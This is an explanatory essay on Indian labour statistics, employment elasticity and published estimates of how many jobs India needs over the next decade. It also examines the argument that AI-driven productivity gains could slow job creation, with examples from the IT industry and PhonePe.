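# Will AI bring jobless growth to India, and how many jobs will its young workforce need?

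## Jobless growth, and how India counts who is working

Jobless growth is economic growth that creates few or no additional jobs. The phrase comes up often in India, where output is growing by nearly 8 per cent a year, several million people join the labour force annually, and most workers have no employer. AI systems that write software, answer customers and process documents have added to the concern, because firms may now be able to produce more without hiring as many people as before. Whether this leads to jobless growth depends on the technology, how the economy responds to it, and what counts as a job. India's official definition of employment is broad, covering both a salaried engineer in Bengaluru and a woman who spends a few hours a week helping unpaid on her family's farm.

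Jobless growth strictly means that output grows while employment does not, but Indian writers rarely use the term that way. Basu (2026), in *Explained*, a New Indian Express article on the country's employment figures, uses it for an economy in which jobs and wages grow much more slowly than output and profits. Writers often also complain about the quality of new work, which may be casual, unpaid or so unproductive that nobody with a choice would take it. Data for a single year can therefore show that employment in India is growing but that the new work is poor.

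### Output, employment and productivity

An economy's output equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, which economists call labour productivity. When the changes are small, the growth rates simply add up:

output growth ≈ employment growth + productivity growth

Employment elasticity is employment growth divided by GDP growth. If GDP grows by 8 per cent and employment by 2 per cent, the elasticity is 0.25 and output per worker has grown by roughly 6 per cent.

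This is true by definition, whatever causes the growth. It also means that employment grows more slowly than output in every economy where productivity is rising, so the looser definition of jobless growth is not enough of a test by itself. If employment grew as fast as output (an elasticity of 1), the average worker would produce no more than the year before, and average pay would have little room to rise.

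It is better to compare job growth with the growth of the adult population. If the number of people aged 15 and over grows by 2 per cent a year and output by 8 per cent, an elasticity of 0.25 is just enough to keep the employment rate (the share of those people who are working) steady, and the rate falls if the elasticity is lower. To bring more women into work or move people off farms, a country needs non-farm jobs to grow faster than the adult population.

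Suppose AI adds one percentage point to India's annual productivity growth. If output growth stays the same, employment growth falls by one point. If lower prices and higher incomes also raise output growth by one point, employment growth does not change, and if they raise it by more, employment grows faster than before. Much of the argument over AI and Indian jobs is about how much output growth would rise.

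### The weekly and annual measures

India's main source of employment data is the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), which the National Statistics Office, part of the statistics ministry, has run since 2017. The survey produces two sets of figures that differ a good deal, and newspapers often quote them side by side without noting the difference.

The weekly measure, "current weekly status", covers the seven days before the interview. People who worked for at least one hour in that week are employed, and those who did no work but looked for it or were available for it are unemployed. Everyone else is outside the labour force. IANS's *India records increase in employment during July-Sep quarter* (2026) put the unemployment rate on this measure at 5.1 per cent in July to September 2026, with 4.3 per cent in rural areas and 6.8 per cent in towns and cities. EconoTimes' *India's October Jobless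 Rate Falls to 4.9%, Below Poll Forecast* (2026) reported a monthly figure of 4.9 per cent for October.

The annual measure, "usual status", is based on what a person did over the past year. Interviewers first establish what the person did for most of that time, then ask about side activity. Someone who mainly studied, kept house or looked for work still counts as employed if they also worked for at least 30 days. Vision IAS's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026) reports that, on this measure, unemployment was 3.1 per cent and the employment rate 57.4 per cent in 2025.

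Two things push the annual unemployment rate down. First, a construction worker who had work for nine months but none last week counts as unemployed on the weekly measure and employed on the annual one. Second, the 30-day rule counts some people as employed even though they spent most of the year looking for work, and it also counts many who were not looking at all. The different dates of the two measures explain very little of the gap between them. The National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS)* (2026) for April to June 2026 gives a quarterly series in which the weekly employment rate stayed between 52.0 and 53.1 per cent from April to December 2025, well below the annual rate of 57.4 per cent.

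Women account for most of the gap. The National Statistics Office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026) puts the participation rate, the share of people aged 15 and over who are working or looking for work, at 40.0 per cent for women and 79.1 per cent for men. The weekly rates during 2025 were about five or six points lower for women and about two points lower for men, as one would expect if many women work at sowing and harvest but not in between.

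### Why unemployment can be low where jobs are scarce

Unpaid relatives who help on a family farm or in a family shop count as employed on both measures. It makes sense to include them because GDP counts the family's crop no matter who harvested it, so leaving them out would make Indian farming look more productive than it is. Cooking and childcare for one's own household do not count as employment.

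However, employment is a poor guide to the demand for labour. Suppose three members of a family do all the work on their farm, and a son who has lost his factory job in the city comes home to join them. The harvest is no bigger. The survey still counts him as employed, so total employment and the unemployment rate stay the same, although the economy has one fewer factory job and four people now share the work of three.

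Economists call his condition underemployment, which means having work that gives too few hours, too little pay or too little use of one's skills. It is common where few people can draw unemployment benefit. Poor households cannot afford to have an adult spend months searching, so people take what work there is or make their own. An unemployment rate of 5.1 per cent, or roughly 31 million people, therefore counts only those who were still available for work but had not found even an hour of it in a week, and leaves out everyone who has some work and needs more.

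Much of this is hidden in self-employment, though many self-employed people do well. Basu reports that in 2025 the self-employed made up 56.2 per cent of all workers on the annual measure, down from 57.5 per cent the year before, while the share in regular salaried work rose from 22.4 to 23.6 per cent. Casual labourers, whom employers pay by the day, made up the remaining 20.2 per cent. Fewer than half of India's workers are therefore in wage employment, whether salaried or casual.

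Open unemployment is concentrated among people who are better able to wait for a job. Among those aged 15 to 29, the rate was 9.9 per cent in 2025, three times the rate for all adults, according to Vision IAS's summary of the annual report. Among people with at least secondary schooling, a much broader group than graduates alone, it was 6.5 per cent, down from 7.0 per cent, according to the National Statistics Office. Both figures use the annual measure, which gives the lower unemployment rate of the two measures. They also exclude young people who have given up looking for work. Of those aged 15 to 24, 21.0 per cent were neither working nor in education or training, though that share includes many young women who keep house.

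### How fast employment is growing

GDP grew by 7.9 per cent in July to September 2026 compared with the same quarter of 2025, after 7.8 per cent in April to June, according to official figures reported in Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026). Over the same year, the weekly employment rate rose from 52.2 to 52.7 per cent. That rate is a share of the adult population, which also grew, so India would add millions of workers a year even if the rate stayed the same. Basu and many commentators are therefore mistaken to compare the 7.9 per cent with the half-point rise as evidence of jobless growth.

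The right comparison is between numbers of workers. The National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS)* (2026) for October to December 2025 reports that an average of 562 million people were at work in July to September 2025. The Times of Oman's *India's unemployment rate falls to 5.1% in July-September as rural joblessness declines* (2026) reports the ministry's count for the same quarter of 2026 as 579 million. Both figures cover all work, farm and non-farm, paid and unpaid.

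| Weekly measure, people aged 15 and over | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, all work | 562 million | 579 million | +17 million (3.0%) |
| Men | 396 million | 405 million | +9 million (2.3%) |
| Women | 166 million | 174 million | +8 million (4.8%) |
| Employment rate | 52.2% | 52.7% | +0.5 points |
| Rural employment rate | 54.7% | 55.6% | +0.9 points |
| Urban employment rate | 47.2% | 46.9% | −0.3 points |
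| Adult population (count divided by rate) | about 1,077 million | about 1,099 million | +22 million (2.0%) |

Employment therefore grew by 3.0 per cent. Dividing that by GDP growth of 7.9 per cent gives an employment elasticity of about 0.38. Output per worker rose by a little under 5 per cent. Treating the half-point rise in the employment rate as employment growth would give an elasticity of 0.06, about a sixth of the true figure. Of the 17 million additional workers, about 11.5 million came from growth in the adult population and the other 5.5 million from the rise in the employment rate.

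The elasticity of 0.38 is not very reliable. The statistics office estimates employment by applying the survey's employment rate to the health ministry's population projections, so any error in the projections carries into employment growth. If the adult population grew by 1.5 per cent rather than 2.0, employment grew by about 2.5 per cent and the elasticity was nearer 0.31. The estimate is also subject to sampling error. The survey reached 555,593 people in the quarter, a very large sample, but Makhana Mornings' *India's quarterly unemployment falls as rural work participation rises* (2026) rightly cautions that some small movements may not be statistically significant.

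In the previous quarter, April to June 2026, GDP grew by 7.8 per cent, but the employment rate fell by 0.3 points from a year earlier, to 51.7 per cent. The National Statistics Office put the number of people at work at 566 million. If the adult population was again growing at about 2 per cent, employment rose by about 1.5 per cent and the elasticity was around 0.2, half that of the following quarter and too low to keep the employment rate steady. These are the only two quarters so far with a national figure from a year earlier for comparison, because the office redesigned the survey in January 2025 and its quarterly bulletins covered only urban areas before April to June of that year.

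Comparing one quarter with the next is even more misleading. Between April to June and July to September 2026, the count rose by 13 million and agriculture's share of rural workers rose from 52.9 to 56.7 per cent, largely because farm work is seasonal. Agriculture's share was slightly lower than in July to September 2025, when it was 57.7 per cent.

Employment is rising by between 8 and 17 million a year, so even the lower of the two elasticities rules out jobless growth in the strict sense. The looser claim is harder to dismiss, because the whole rise in the employment rate was rural. The urban rate slipped from 47.2 to 46.9 per cent, which officials described as stable, according to IANS. Output grew much faster outside farming. Xinhua reports growth of 9.6 per cent in industry and construction, 8.8 per cent in services, and 11.8 per cent in the group that includes finance, real estate,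 IT and professional services. Farming and the rest of the primary sector grew by 1.2 per cent. The rural increase need not be farm work, since villages also have shops, workshops and building sites, but the fastest-growing parts of the economy did not raise the share of city-dwellers with a job.

Some of the new work may be in non-farm businesses that are not registered as companies, which a separate official survey covers. Employment in these businesses rose by 16.9 per cent in the year to July–September 2026, to 150.3 million, according to IANS's *India's informal sector clocks 17 pc rise in employment in July-Sep* (2026). That is an increase of nearly 22 million, more than the PLFS found for the entire economy. Both surveys can be right only if employment on farms, in companies and in government fell by several million, or if many people run a small business alongside other work and the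 two surveys classify them differently. The second explanation seems more likely, though such a large rise in one year is also a reason for some suspicion of the business survey itself. Its description of the businesses is easier to accept. It counted 94.7 million of them, with an average of 1.6 workers each including the owner, and working owners made up 62 per cent of their workers.

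## How many jobs India needs over the next ten years

Published estimates of how many jobs India needs range from about 5 million to 20 million a year, mainly because economists disagree about whom to count as needing a job. Some count only the growth of the labour force at today's participation rate. Others add women who are outside the labour force but might join it, people who will leave farming, or both. Some estimates cover all work and others only non-farm work, a distinction newspapers often omit. Uncertainty about population explains little of the range, because everyone who will be 15 or older in 2036 is already alive.

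### Why the estimates differ

The narrowest estimates count new entrants to the workforce. In September 2025 Morgan Stanley's economists, led by Chetan Ahya, wrote that 84 million people would join India's workforce over the next decade, according to Outlook Business' *India's Economy Has to Grow at 12.2 Percent to Avoid Underemployment Crisis*. *India Needs Double Growth to Solve Jobs Crisis*, a summary by the exam-coaching firm Vajiram & Ravi, instead describes the 84 million as the growth of the workforce if participation does not rise, which subtracts the people who leave. India has nearly 367 million young people of working age, according to Smile Foundation's *The Youth Is Skilled, Where Are the Jobs?*. If that means ages 15 to 29, as it usually does in India, about 24 million people reach any given age each year, or 240 million in a decade. Many of them will never look for work, and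 others will replace people who retire or die. The 84 million must therefore be net growth, and should be compared with the net rise in employment rather than the number of people firms hire.

Sengupta (2026), in *Tackling India's jobs plight*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts the number of entrants to India's labour market at 8 to 10 million a year, consistent with Morgan Stanley's figure. Pokharna (2026), in *AI and the vanishing first job*, gives the same range, citing the World Bank and the International Labour Organization. The World Bank's *Jobs* (2026) puts the number for the whole of South Asia at 16 million a year, of whom about 10 million find work.

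Estimates of how many jobs India needs depend most on assumptions about how many women will join the labour force. *Advancing India's Structural Transformation and Catch-up to the Technology Frontier*, an IMF working paper by Alonso and MacDonald (2024), estimates that India will need 60 million more jobs between 2022 and 2030 if participation stays at 53 per cent and 148 million if it rises to 60 per cent. Citigroup's economists estimated that India needs about 12 million jobs a year to absorb new entrants, according to Bloomberg's *India Will Fail to Plug Jobs Gap Even With 7% Growth* (2024). They probably also assumed that participation would rise, because new entrants at today's rate would need only about 8 million jobs a year.

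People who leave farming need new jobs but do not add to the number of people who need work, so they matter only in estimates of non-farm jobs. The *Employment and Skill Development* chapter of the 2023-24 Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, put the need at nearly 8 million non-farm jobs a year. The consultancy McKinsey had earlier called for at least 90 million jobs by 2030, counting new entrants, people leaving farms and more working women, according to People Matters' *India needs to create 90 MN jobs by 2030*. Alonso and MacDonald give McKinsey's full range as 90 to 145 million non-farm jobs and also cite the economist Ashoka Mody's estimate of 200 million jobs by 2033.

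| Estimate | Date | Period | Jobs needed | What it counts | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, in Outlook Business | Sept 2025 | Ten years | 84 million entrants (8.4 million a year) | Net growth of the labour force | Participation does not rise |
| Sengupta | March 2026 | Each year | 8–10 million entrants | People entering the labour market | Not given in the paper's summary |
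| Citigroup, in Bloomberg | July 2024 | Ten years | 12 million a year | All work | New entrants find work; participation probably rises |
| Alonso and MacDonald, low | July 2024 | 2022–2030 | 60 million (7.5 million a year) | All work, weekly measure | Participation stays at 53%, unemployment at 5.7% |
| Alonso and MacDonald, high | July 2024 | 2022–2030 | 148 million (18.5 million a year) | All work, weekly measure | Participation rises to 60% |
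| Economic Survey | July 2024 | 2024–2036 | 7.85 million a year to 2030 | Non-farm work | More women work; farming's share of workers falls to a quarter by 2047 |
| McKinsey, in Alonso and MacDonald | 2020 | To 2030 | 90–145 million | Non-farm work | New entrants, people leaving farms, more working women |
| Mody, in Alonso and MacDonald | 2023 | To 2033 | 200 million | Not specified | Not specified |

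Unpaid work in a family shop would count towards all of the job targets, including the non-farm ones, because none of these figures is for wage employment alone.

### The government's 8 million

V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, has repeated the figure of 8 million for several years. He said in New York in April 2025 that India must generate at least that many jobs a year for the next 10 to 12 years (Careers360, *India to generate 8 million jobs per year for next 10-12 years*, 2025). He gave the figure again at an AI summit in New Delhi (Semafor, *India warns over AI’s threat to youth population*, 2026). Neither article mentions that the original estimate covers only non-farm jobs.

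The Economic Survey estimates that India will need between 7.7 and 8.1 million new non-farm jobs every year to 2036. It starts from a workforce of about 565 million in 2022-23, on the annual measure, when 54.4 per cent of males and 27.0 per cent of females of all ages were working. The Survey holds the male rate constant, raises the female rate by one percentage point a year to 40 per cent in 2036, and applies both rates to the health ministry's population projections to estimate workforce growth. It then adds the workers who leave farming, assuming that agriculture's share of workers falls by 0.87 percentage points a year, from 45.8 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2047.

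These assumptions imply a much larger number. India has roughly 680 million women and girls, so if their employment rate rises by one percentage point a year, nearly 7 million more of them will work each year. Population growth adds about 4 million workers a year at unchanged employment rates. Together these add about 11 million workers a year, not counting people who leave farming for other work. If India's population reaches 1,522 million in 2036, as its National Commission on Population projects, the Survey's assumptions require non-farm employment to rise from about 306 million to about 470 million, or by 12 to 13 million a year.

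If women's employment rate stays at 27 per cent, the same calculation gives 7.9 million a year, almost exactly the published figure. The Survey may therefore have left the rise in women's employment out of its calculation. Either way, 8 million a year looks like the number of non-farm jobs needed if people leave farms and women's employment rate does not change.

The difference affects how hard the target is to reach. *India's Jobs in Transition*, from ICPP, a policy centre at Ashoka University, counts about 104 million jobs added between 2018 and 2025. More than 40 million of them were in farming, which leaves at most 9 million a year elsewhere. By that count, India has recently been creating about 8 million non-farm jobs a year, but not 12 million.

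### The IMF paper's range

Alonso and MacDonald count all work, including farming, so people who leave farms for other jobs do not add to their total. India had just over a billion people aged 15 and over in 2022, of whom 523 million were working. The United Nations projects 1,169 million people in that age group in 2030. If 53 per cent of them are in the labour force and 5.7 per cent of those are unemployed, as in 2022, about 584 million will have work. The low figure of 60 million is the approximate increase from 2022.

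The high estimate assumes a participation rate of 60 per cent, which was India's rate in 2005 according to an older survey and is roughly the average for the large emerging economies in the G20. It counts the gap between 53 and 60 per cent as people who have given up looking for work, and puts the shortage of jobs in 2022 at 80 million. Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, gave the range of 60 to 148 million in a speech in Delhi, but Business Insider India reported only the upper end in its headline, *India needs to create 148 million additional jobs by 2030* (2024).

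Alonso and MacDonald also estimate that India will need 143 to 324 million more jobs by 2050, but the upper end is too high. They get 324 million by adding the 80 million missing jobs, 148 million to 2030 and 96 million after that, but the 148 million already includes the missing jobs. Participation of 60 per cent in 2030 would mean about 661 million people at work, 138 million more than were actually working in 2022 and fairly close to 148 million. Without the double counting, the upper estimate is about 244 million, or nearly 9 million a year instead of 11.6 million.

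A footnote in the same paper gives a more useful estimate for the coming decade. Under the Indian commission's population projections, rather than the UN's, India needs 101 to 193 million jobs between 2020 and 2036, or 6 to 12 million a year. This range counts all work and leaves out underemployment, which the paper calls important but hard to quantify.

Another common calculation compares growth in jobs with growth in the adult population. Afridi (2025), in a paper for a conference of the Delhi research institute NCAER, notes that the working-age population has grown by about 90 million since 2017-18 and employment by about 60 million, and concludes that India fell short by around 5 million jobs a year. That would be a shortfall only if every additional adult wanted a job. With participation at 55 per cent, 90 million more adults add about 50 million people to the labour force, so India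 created slightly more jobs than it needed by this measure, which does not account for the quality of those jobs.

### A projection from the latest figures

The projection starts from the 579 million people at work in July to September 2026, counting all work on the weekly measure. Unemployment was 5.1 per cent, so the labour force was 610 million, or 55.5 per cent of adults.

If 84 million people enter the labour force, as Morgan Stanley projects, it will reach 694 million in 2036. To keep unemployment at 5.1 per cent, 94.9 per cent of the entrants, or 80 million people, would need to find work. Employment would have to grow by 1.3 per cent a year, from 579 million to 659 million. Even then, the number of unemployed people would rise from 31 million to 35 million, because the same rate would apply to a larger labour force.

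A labour force of 694 million at 55.5 per cent participation implies 1,251 million adults in 2036. If participation rose to 63 per cent, a scenario Morgan Stanley also considered, the labour force would be 788 million, and 748 million of them would have work. That is about 170 million more than today, and employment would have to grow by 2.6 per cent a year.

Agriculture employed 43 per cent of workers in 2025, according to Pokharna. At that share, the latest count of workers includes about 249 million people on farms and 330 million in other work. If a tenth of all workers left farming, 58 million more people would need non-farm jobs. Total employment would not need to grow any faster, but the number of non-farm jobs needed would rise from 80 million to 138 million, or from about 170 million to 227 million if participation also reaches 63 per cent. These non-farm figures assume that all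 the additional workers find jobs outside farming.

Morgan Stanley forecasts that India's GDP will grow by 6.5 per cent a year over the decade, according to Economic Times' *India must grow 12% to address job-skill mismatch*. That is well below the current rate of nearly 8 per cent. Dividing each case's employment growth rate by 6.5 per cent gives the employment elasticity that case requires.

| Case, 2026–2036 | More jobs, all work | Growth a year | Elasticity needed | More non-farm jobs | Growth a year | Non-farm elasticity needed |
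|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation stays at 55.5% | 80 million | 1.3% | 0.20 | 80 million | 2.2% | 0.34 |
| Same, and a tenth of workers leave farms | 80 million | 1.3% | 0.20 | 138 million | 3.5% | 0.55 |
| Participation rises to 63% | 170 million | 2.6% | 0.40 | 170 million | 4.2% | 0.65 |
| Same, and a tenth of workers leave farms | 170 million | 2.6% | 0.40 | 227 million | 5.4% | 0.83 |

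The last column divides non-farm job growth by the growth of the whole economy. The non-farm economy usually grows somewhat faster, so the true requirements are a little lower.

Either of India's two recent employment elasticities, 0.2 and 0.38, would be roughly enough to provide jobs for new entrants. Reaching 63 per cent participation would require an elasticity slightly above 0.38 every year for ten years. If GDP keeps growing at 7.8 per cent, the required elasticities fall to 0.17 for new entrants and 0.33 for 63 per cent participation. The non-farm requirements are much harder to meet, particularly if many people leave farming.

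Moving workers out of farming would generate some of the growth needed to employ them, because a worker produces far more on average in a factory or office than in a field. Alonso and MacDonald estimate that moving 5 per cent of the workforce out of agriculture would raise GDP growth by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, with the larger gain if the workers go into manufacturing. They assume that machines keep farm output from falling and that all the workers who leave find jobs, so their estimate doesn't show whether India can create enough jobs.

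The table also shows how fast productivity can grow if India is to create enough jobs. With GDP growing by 6.5 per cent a year, output per worker can rise by about 5.1 per cent a year if India needs to employ only the entrants, and by 3.8 per cent if participation reaches 63 per cent. If AI raised productivity growth from 5.1 to 6.1 per cent and GDP growth stayed the same, India would add about 20 million jobs over the decade instead of 80 million.

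### How likely is each case?

Reaching 63 per cent depends almost entirely on more women joining the labour force, since most men already work or look for work. Women's weekly participation rate would have to rise by about 15 points, to around 50 per cent. The rate was 35.0 per cent in October 2026, up 0.8 points in a year, according to IANS's *India registers improvement in employment in Oct, rural areas lead* (2026). At that pace the increase would take nearly twenty years, so 170 million is probably too high a forecast for 2036. It is a better guide to how many people would work if many more women had jobs they could take.

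It is also unsafe to assume that participation will stay constant. Carnegie Endowment (2014) published a projection that India would need just over 5 million jobs a year between 2015 and 2025 if employment rates did not change, but ICPP finds that the employment rate rose from 47 to 56.2 per cent between 2018 and 2025. If women's participation keeps rising at its recent pace, the need will fall between the two cases, at around 120 million jobs over the decade.

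The figure of 84 million entrants may be somewhat high. The National Commission on Population projects 1,216 million adults in 2036, 117 million more than in the latest quarter. At today's participation rate, that means about 65 million entrants and 62 million jobs. The UN's projections for 2030 and 2050 imply only slightly more. But the commission's projections are older than Morgan Stanley's note, and a difference of about 20 million jobs is small compared with the effect of the participation rate.

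### Morgan Stanley's growth thresholds

According to Economic Times, Morgan Stanley calculated that India's GDP must grow by an average of 7.4 per cent a year to keep unemployment stable if labour force participation does not change. It must grow by 9.3 per cent if participation rises to 63 per cent, and by 12.2 per cent to deal with underemployment. Growth averaged 6.1 per cent over the previous decade.

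Neither Economic Times nor Outlook Business gives the elasticity or productivity growth behind these rates, or the number of underemployed people included in the calculation. Employment growth of 1.3 per cent with GDP growth of 7.4 per cent implies an elasticity of 0.18, while 2.6 per cent with 9.3 per cent implies 0.28, so the bank cannot have applied a single elasticity to both cases over the same ten years. Implied productivity growth is more consistent, at about 6.0 per cent in the first case and 6.5 per cent in the second. The bank probably assumed fairly fast productivity growth and calculated how much more GDP growth would be needed to employ everyone.

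On the same reasoning, 12.2 per cent growth would increase employment by more than 5 per cent a year, or around 400 million jobs in a decade. Nearly 1,000 million people would be working, about four-fifths of all adults. That total makes sense only if most of the new jobs replace poor ones that people already have. If 170 million of them absorb growth in the labour force, the remaining 230 million, roughly, would be nearly enough to replace every farm job in India. The 12.2 per cent threshold is an estimate of the growth needed to rebuild most of the labour market in ten years, so it is a poor test of whether growth is creating enough jobs.

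Morgan Stanley's 7.4 per cent growth threshold is more relevant, but it fits badly with official data. Growth averaged well below 7.4 per cent between 2017-18 and 2022-23, so by the bank's reckoning unemployment should have risen. The Economic Survey instead shows unemployment on the weekly measure falling from 8.7 to 5.1 per cent, while participation rose from 48.4 to 54.6 per cent. Morgan Stanley could reasonably answer that much of the additional work was on family farms and should not count for much, but that is a claim about the quality of work rather than about unemployment.

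Citigroup expected 7 per cent growth to produce 8 to 9 million jobs a year, which implies that employment grows by a little over 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent of GDP growth. At that ratio, GDP growth of 6.5 per cent would create enough jobs over ten years for roughly all of Morgan Stanley's 84 million entrants. If productivity growth were instead fixed at 6 per cent, the same GDP growth would create fewer than 30 million jobs. Productivity growth usually slows when GDP growth does, so Citigroup's approach seems safer for comparing modestly different growth rates. It would be less safe if AI raised productivity regardless of the pace of GDP growth.

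The Labour Ministry rejected Citigroup's estimate, saying India had generated more than 80 million employment opportunities between 2017-18 and 2021-22, according to Businessworld's *Centre refutes Citigroup’s claims on India’s inability to create enough jobs*. That figure is a fair answer to a claim about all employment, but it is weak evidence about good jobs because it includes farm work and unpaid family work.

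### When the number of entrants falls

Estimates of how long India's demographic advantage will last differ partly because they measure different things. The working-age share of the population will start to fall after 2030, according to Azim Premji University's State of Working India 2026, as summarised in Editorji's *India's young workforce is growing and getting more educated* (2026). But the number of workers will keep rising until 2044, according to People Matters' *Economic Survey 2023-24*. In ANI's *India's Job Creation Challenge* (2026), Bank of America economist Rahul Bajoria gave India 15 to 17 years to benefit from its young population, which would take it to the early 2040s. Nageswaran estimates 10 to 15 years, according to The Hans India's *AI shift poses new risks as India faces massive job crunch*.

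The number of additional jobs India needs each year depends on how much its labour force grows, and that growth slows long before it stops. In the UN projections that Alonso and MacDonald use, the adult population grows by about 15 million a year between 2022 and 2030 and by about 8 million a year between 2030 and 2050. If the share of adults in the labour force stays constant, the number of additional jobs needed falls from 7.5 million a year to just over 4 million.

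These are averages over long periods, so they do not identify a peak year. They suggest that the 84 million entrants will arrive unevenly, and that India will need more than 8 million additional jobs a year in the late 2020s and fewer in the mid-2030s. If AI reduces hiring mostly in the next five years, the reduction will come when the most people are looking for a first job. Rising workforce participation among women could offset much of the later decline in the number of jobs needed.

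### Differences between states

The need for jobs differs between states, though neither the Economic Survey nor Alonso and MacDonald estimate it by state. Birth rates fell earlier in southern states such as Kerala and Tamil Nadu than in most of the north. The Survey cites projections that 60.1 per cent of people in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, are under 30, compared with 55.5 per cent in Chhattisgarh and 52.8 per cent in Haryana.

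Tamil Nadu, Gujarat and Maharashtra have more than 40 per cent of India's factory jobs, while many of the country's young people live in other states. That mismatch may be narrowing, because factory employment grew fastest between 2017-18 and 2021-22 in states with younger populations, including Uttar Pradesh, Haryana and Chhattisgarh. But factories employ only a small share of Indian workers, and young people from the north already move to other states for construction and service jobs. The number of jobs Uttar Pradesh needs therefore depends on how many of its young people leave, which is much harder to project than how many will reach working age.

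## The case that AI will let India grow without enough new jobs

Several economists and investors fear that AI will weaken the link between growth and jobs in India. Nageswaran, the most prominent of them, argues that labour-saving technology suits a rich country that is ageing and short of workers, but is a problem for a country that still adds millions of workers a year. Others have described how the damage could spread, for instance if graduates never get a first job or foreign clients stop sending work to India.

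### Nageswaran's argument

In his preface to the Indian Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2024-25* (2025), Nageswaran wrote that AI was perhaps welcome in fast-ageing societies but might not be in a labour-rich country like India. He argued that policymakers in labour-rich countries had to ask whether they needed AI at all.

Suppose AI lets firms produce the same output with 0.5 per cent fewer workers each year, and output does not grow. In a country whose workforce is shrinking by 0.5 per cent a year, firms could simply not replace workers who retire, and nobody would lose a job. India's labour force is growing by about 1.3 per cent a year, so nearly 8 million entrants a year would find no openings, and firms would also cut nearly 3 million existing jobs. In practice output grows in both countries, but India needs much more growth to keep everyone in work.

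The ministry's economists wrote in Economic Survey 2024-25's *Labour in the AI Era* that a labour-surplus country could not withstand a long period of displacement, and that many Indian IT workers did low-value work that firms could easily automate. India's low income per head made the danger greater, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Warns that India's Labour Market Faces a Greater Threat*. But the economists thought India had time to prepare, because AI was still experimental, unreliable and expensive. Nageswaran tentatively suggested in his preface that some of the fears were misplaced.

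That reassurance is out of date. The economists described original, publishable research as far beyond AI models, but it no longer is. A year later, their *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, in Economic Survey 2025-26, cited a McKinsey survey in which 88 per cent of organisations worldwide used AI in at least one part of their business. But only 7 per cent of those users had fully deployed it, so India may still have some time to prepare.

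Nageswaran has changed his emphasis several times since the preface. In May 2025 he warned companies against deploying so much AI that workers suffered (Outlook Business, *CEA Nageswaran Urges India Inc to Balance AI Ambitions*, 2025). By November he was saying that developers were steering AI towards replacing labour and that large, capital-intensive Indian companies would hire less (Rajora, *India Needs To Find Vocations Least Impacted By AI*, 2025). He suggested making elder care, counselling and plumbing more respectable careers.

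The 2025-26 Survey warned that adopting AI rapidly could raise output but displace workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them, while delaying adoption could trap firms in low productivity. Nageswaran told an AI summit in February 2026 that countries could not adopt AI passively and had to direct it towards mass job creation, according to Outlook India's *AI Must Create Mass Jobs In India, Says Chief Economic Adviser* (2026).

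He sounded calmer in a June interview, saying there was "far too much fear and far too little information" and blaming investment cycles and hype for much of the talk of job losses, according to webindia123's *AI can be more disruptive* (2026). He still thought AI could be more disruptive than earlier technologies because it affects both cognitive and skilled work. By December he was warning of a "time lag which can be very painful" before new jobs appeared, according to Prokerala's *AI may disrupt both manual and cognitive jobs, transition could be painful* (2026). He did not estimate how many jobs India will lose in any of these statements, and he has described the harm as a risk that depends on policy and on how fast AI spreads.

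Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, reaches a similar conclusion by considering trade. He told the same November webinar that middle-skilled workers are still the comparative advantage of many developing countries, so AI that replaces them would close off many of the routes to growth that India and South-East Asia have followed. Morgan Stanley comes closest to forecasting the combination that worries Nageswaran. Its economists expect the economy to grow by 6.5 per cent a year and AI to reduce job growth in IT and domestic services, according to NewKerala's *India set for 6.5 pc average growth over next decade*.

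### One extra point of productivity growth

If GDP grew by 6.5 per cent and employment by 1.3 per cent, India would add about 7.5 million jobs in the first year, starting from the latest count of 579 million workers. The table shows what would happen if productivity growth were one percentage point higher and output growth rose by different amounts in response. All job figures include both farm and non-farm work.

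| Case | Output growth | Productivity growth | Employment growth | New jobs in first year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra productivity | 6.5% | 5.2% | 1.3% | 7.5 million | – |
| One extra point, no extra output | 6.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 1.7 million | −5.8 million |
| One extra point, output up half a point | 7.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 million | −2.9 million |
| One extra point, output up one point | 7.5% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 7.5 million | None |
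| One extra point, output up 1.5 points | 8.0% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 10.4 million | +2.9 million |

The table subtracts one growth rate from the other, which is slightly inexact. A full calculation puts the largest loss nearer 5.5 million. Either way, India would still add jobs, but too few for the people entering the labour force. The loss disappears if output keeps pace with productivity, though many people might still have to change jobs. Nageswaran's case therefore holds only if AI raises productivity across much of the economy and demand grows too slowly to make up for it.

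An extra point across the whole economy is a large effect. India's technology industry employs 5.95 million people, about 1 per cent of all workers, and added 135,000 in the year to March 2026, according to figures from the industry body Nasscom cited in *India's AI Employment Paradox* (Ranjan, 2026). If the industry had added nobody, national employment growth would have been about 0.02 percentage points lower. Even a complete hiring freeze in IT would therefore account for only a small part of the 5.8 million. To account for the rest, AI would also have to save labour in banks, shops, offices and factories, or the loss of IT jobs would have to lead to far fewer jobs elsewhere.

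Even much smaller losses would matter to graduates. The technology industry accounts for roughly 4 per cent of India's salaried jobs, and a larger share of the jobs engineering students hope to get.

### Serving more customers with the same staff

AI can start to save labour without any layoffs. A company that gives its staff AI tools can win new customers without hiring the people it would once have needed to serve them. Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, argues that AI takes over tasks first and jobs later, and gives the example of bots that call customers and close loans for the lender Bajaj Finance.

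The ministry's economists cite a newspaper report about PhonePe, a payments company, which cut its support staff by 60 per cent while AI helped it handle a forty-fold rise in transactions. Each remaining support worker therefore covers about 100 times as many payments. This is an extreme case, because most payments never need a support worker, but it shows how a growing company could need fewer people.

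Ranjan sees the same pattern across the technology industry, where revenue grew by 6.1 per cent in the year to March 2026 and staff by 2.3 per cent. These figures are only limited evidence of AI's effect, because revenue per worker can rise for many other reasons. Revenue is measured in dollars, so it also reflects inflation, exchange rates and the kind of work that clients buy.

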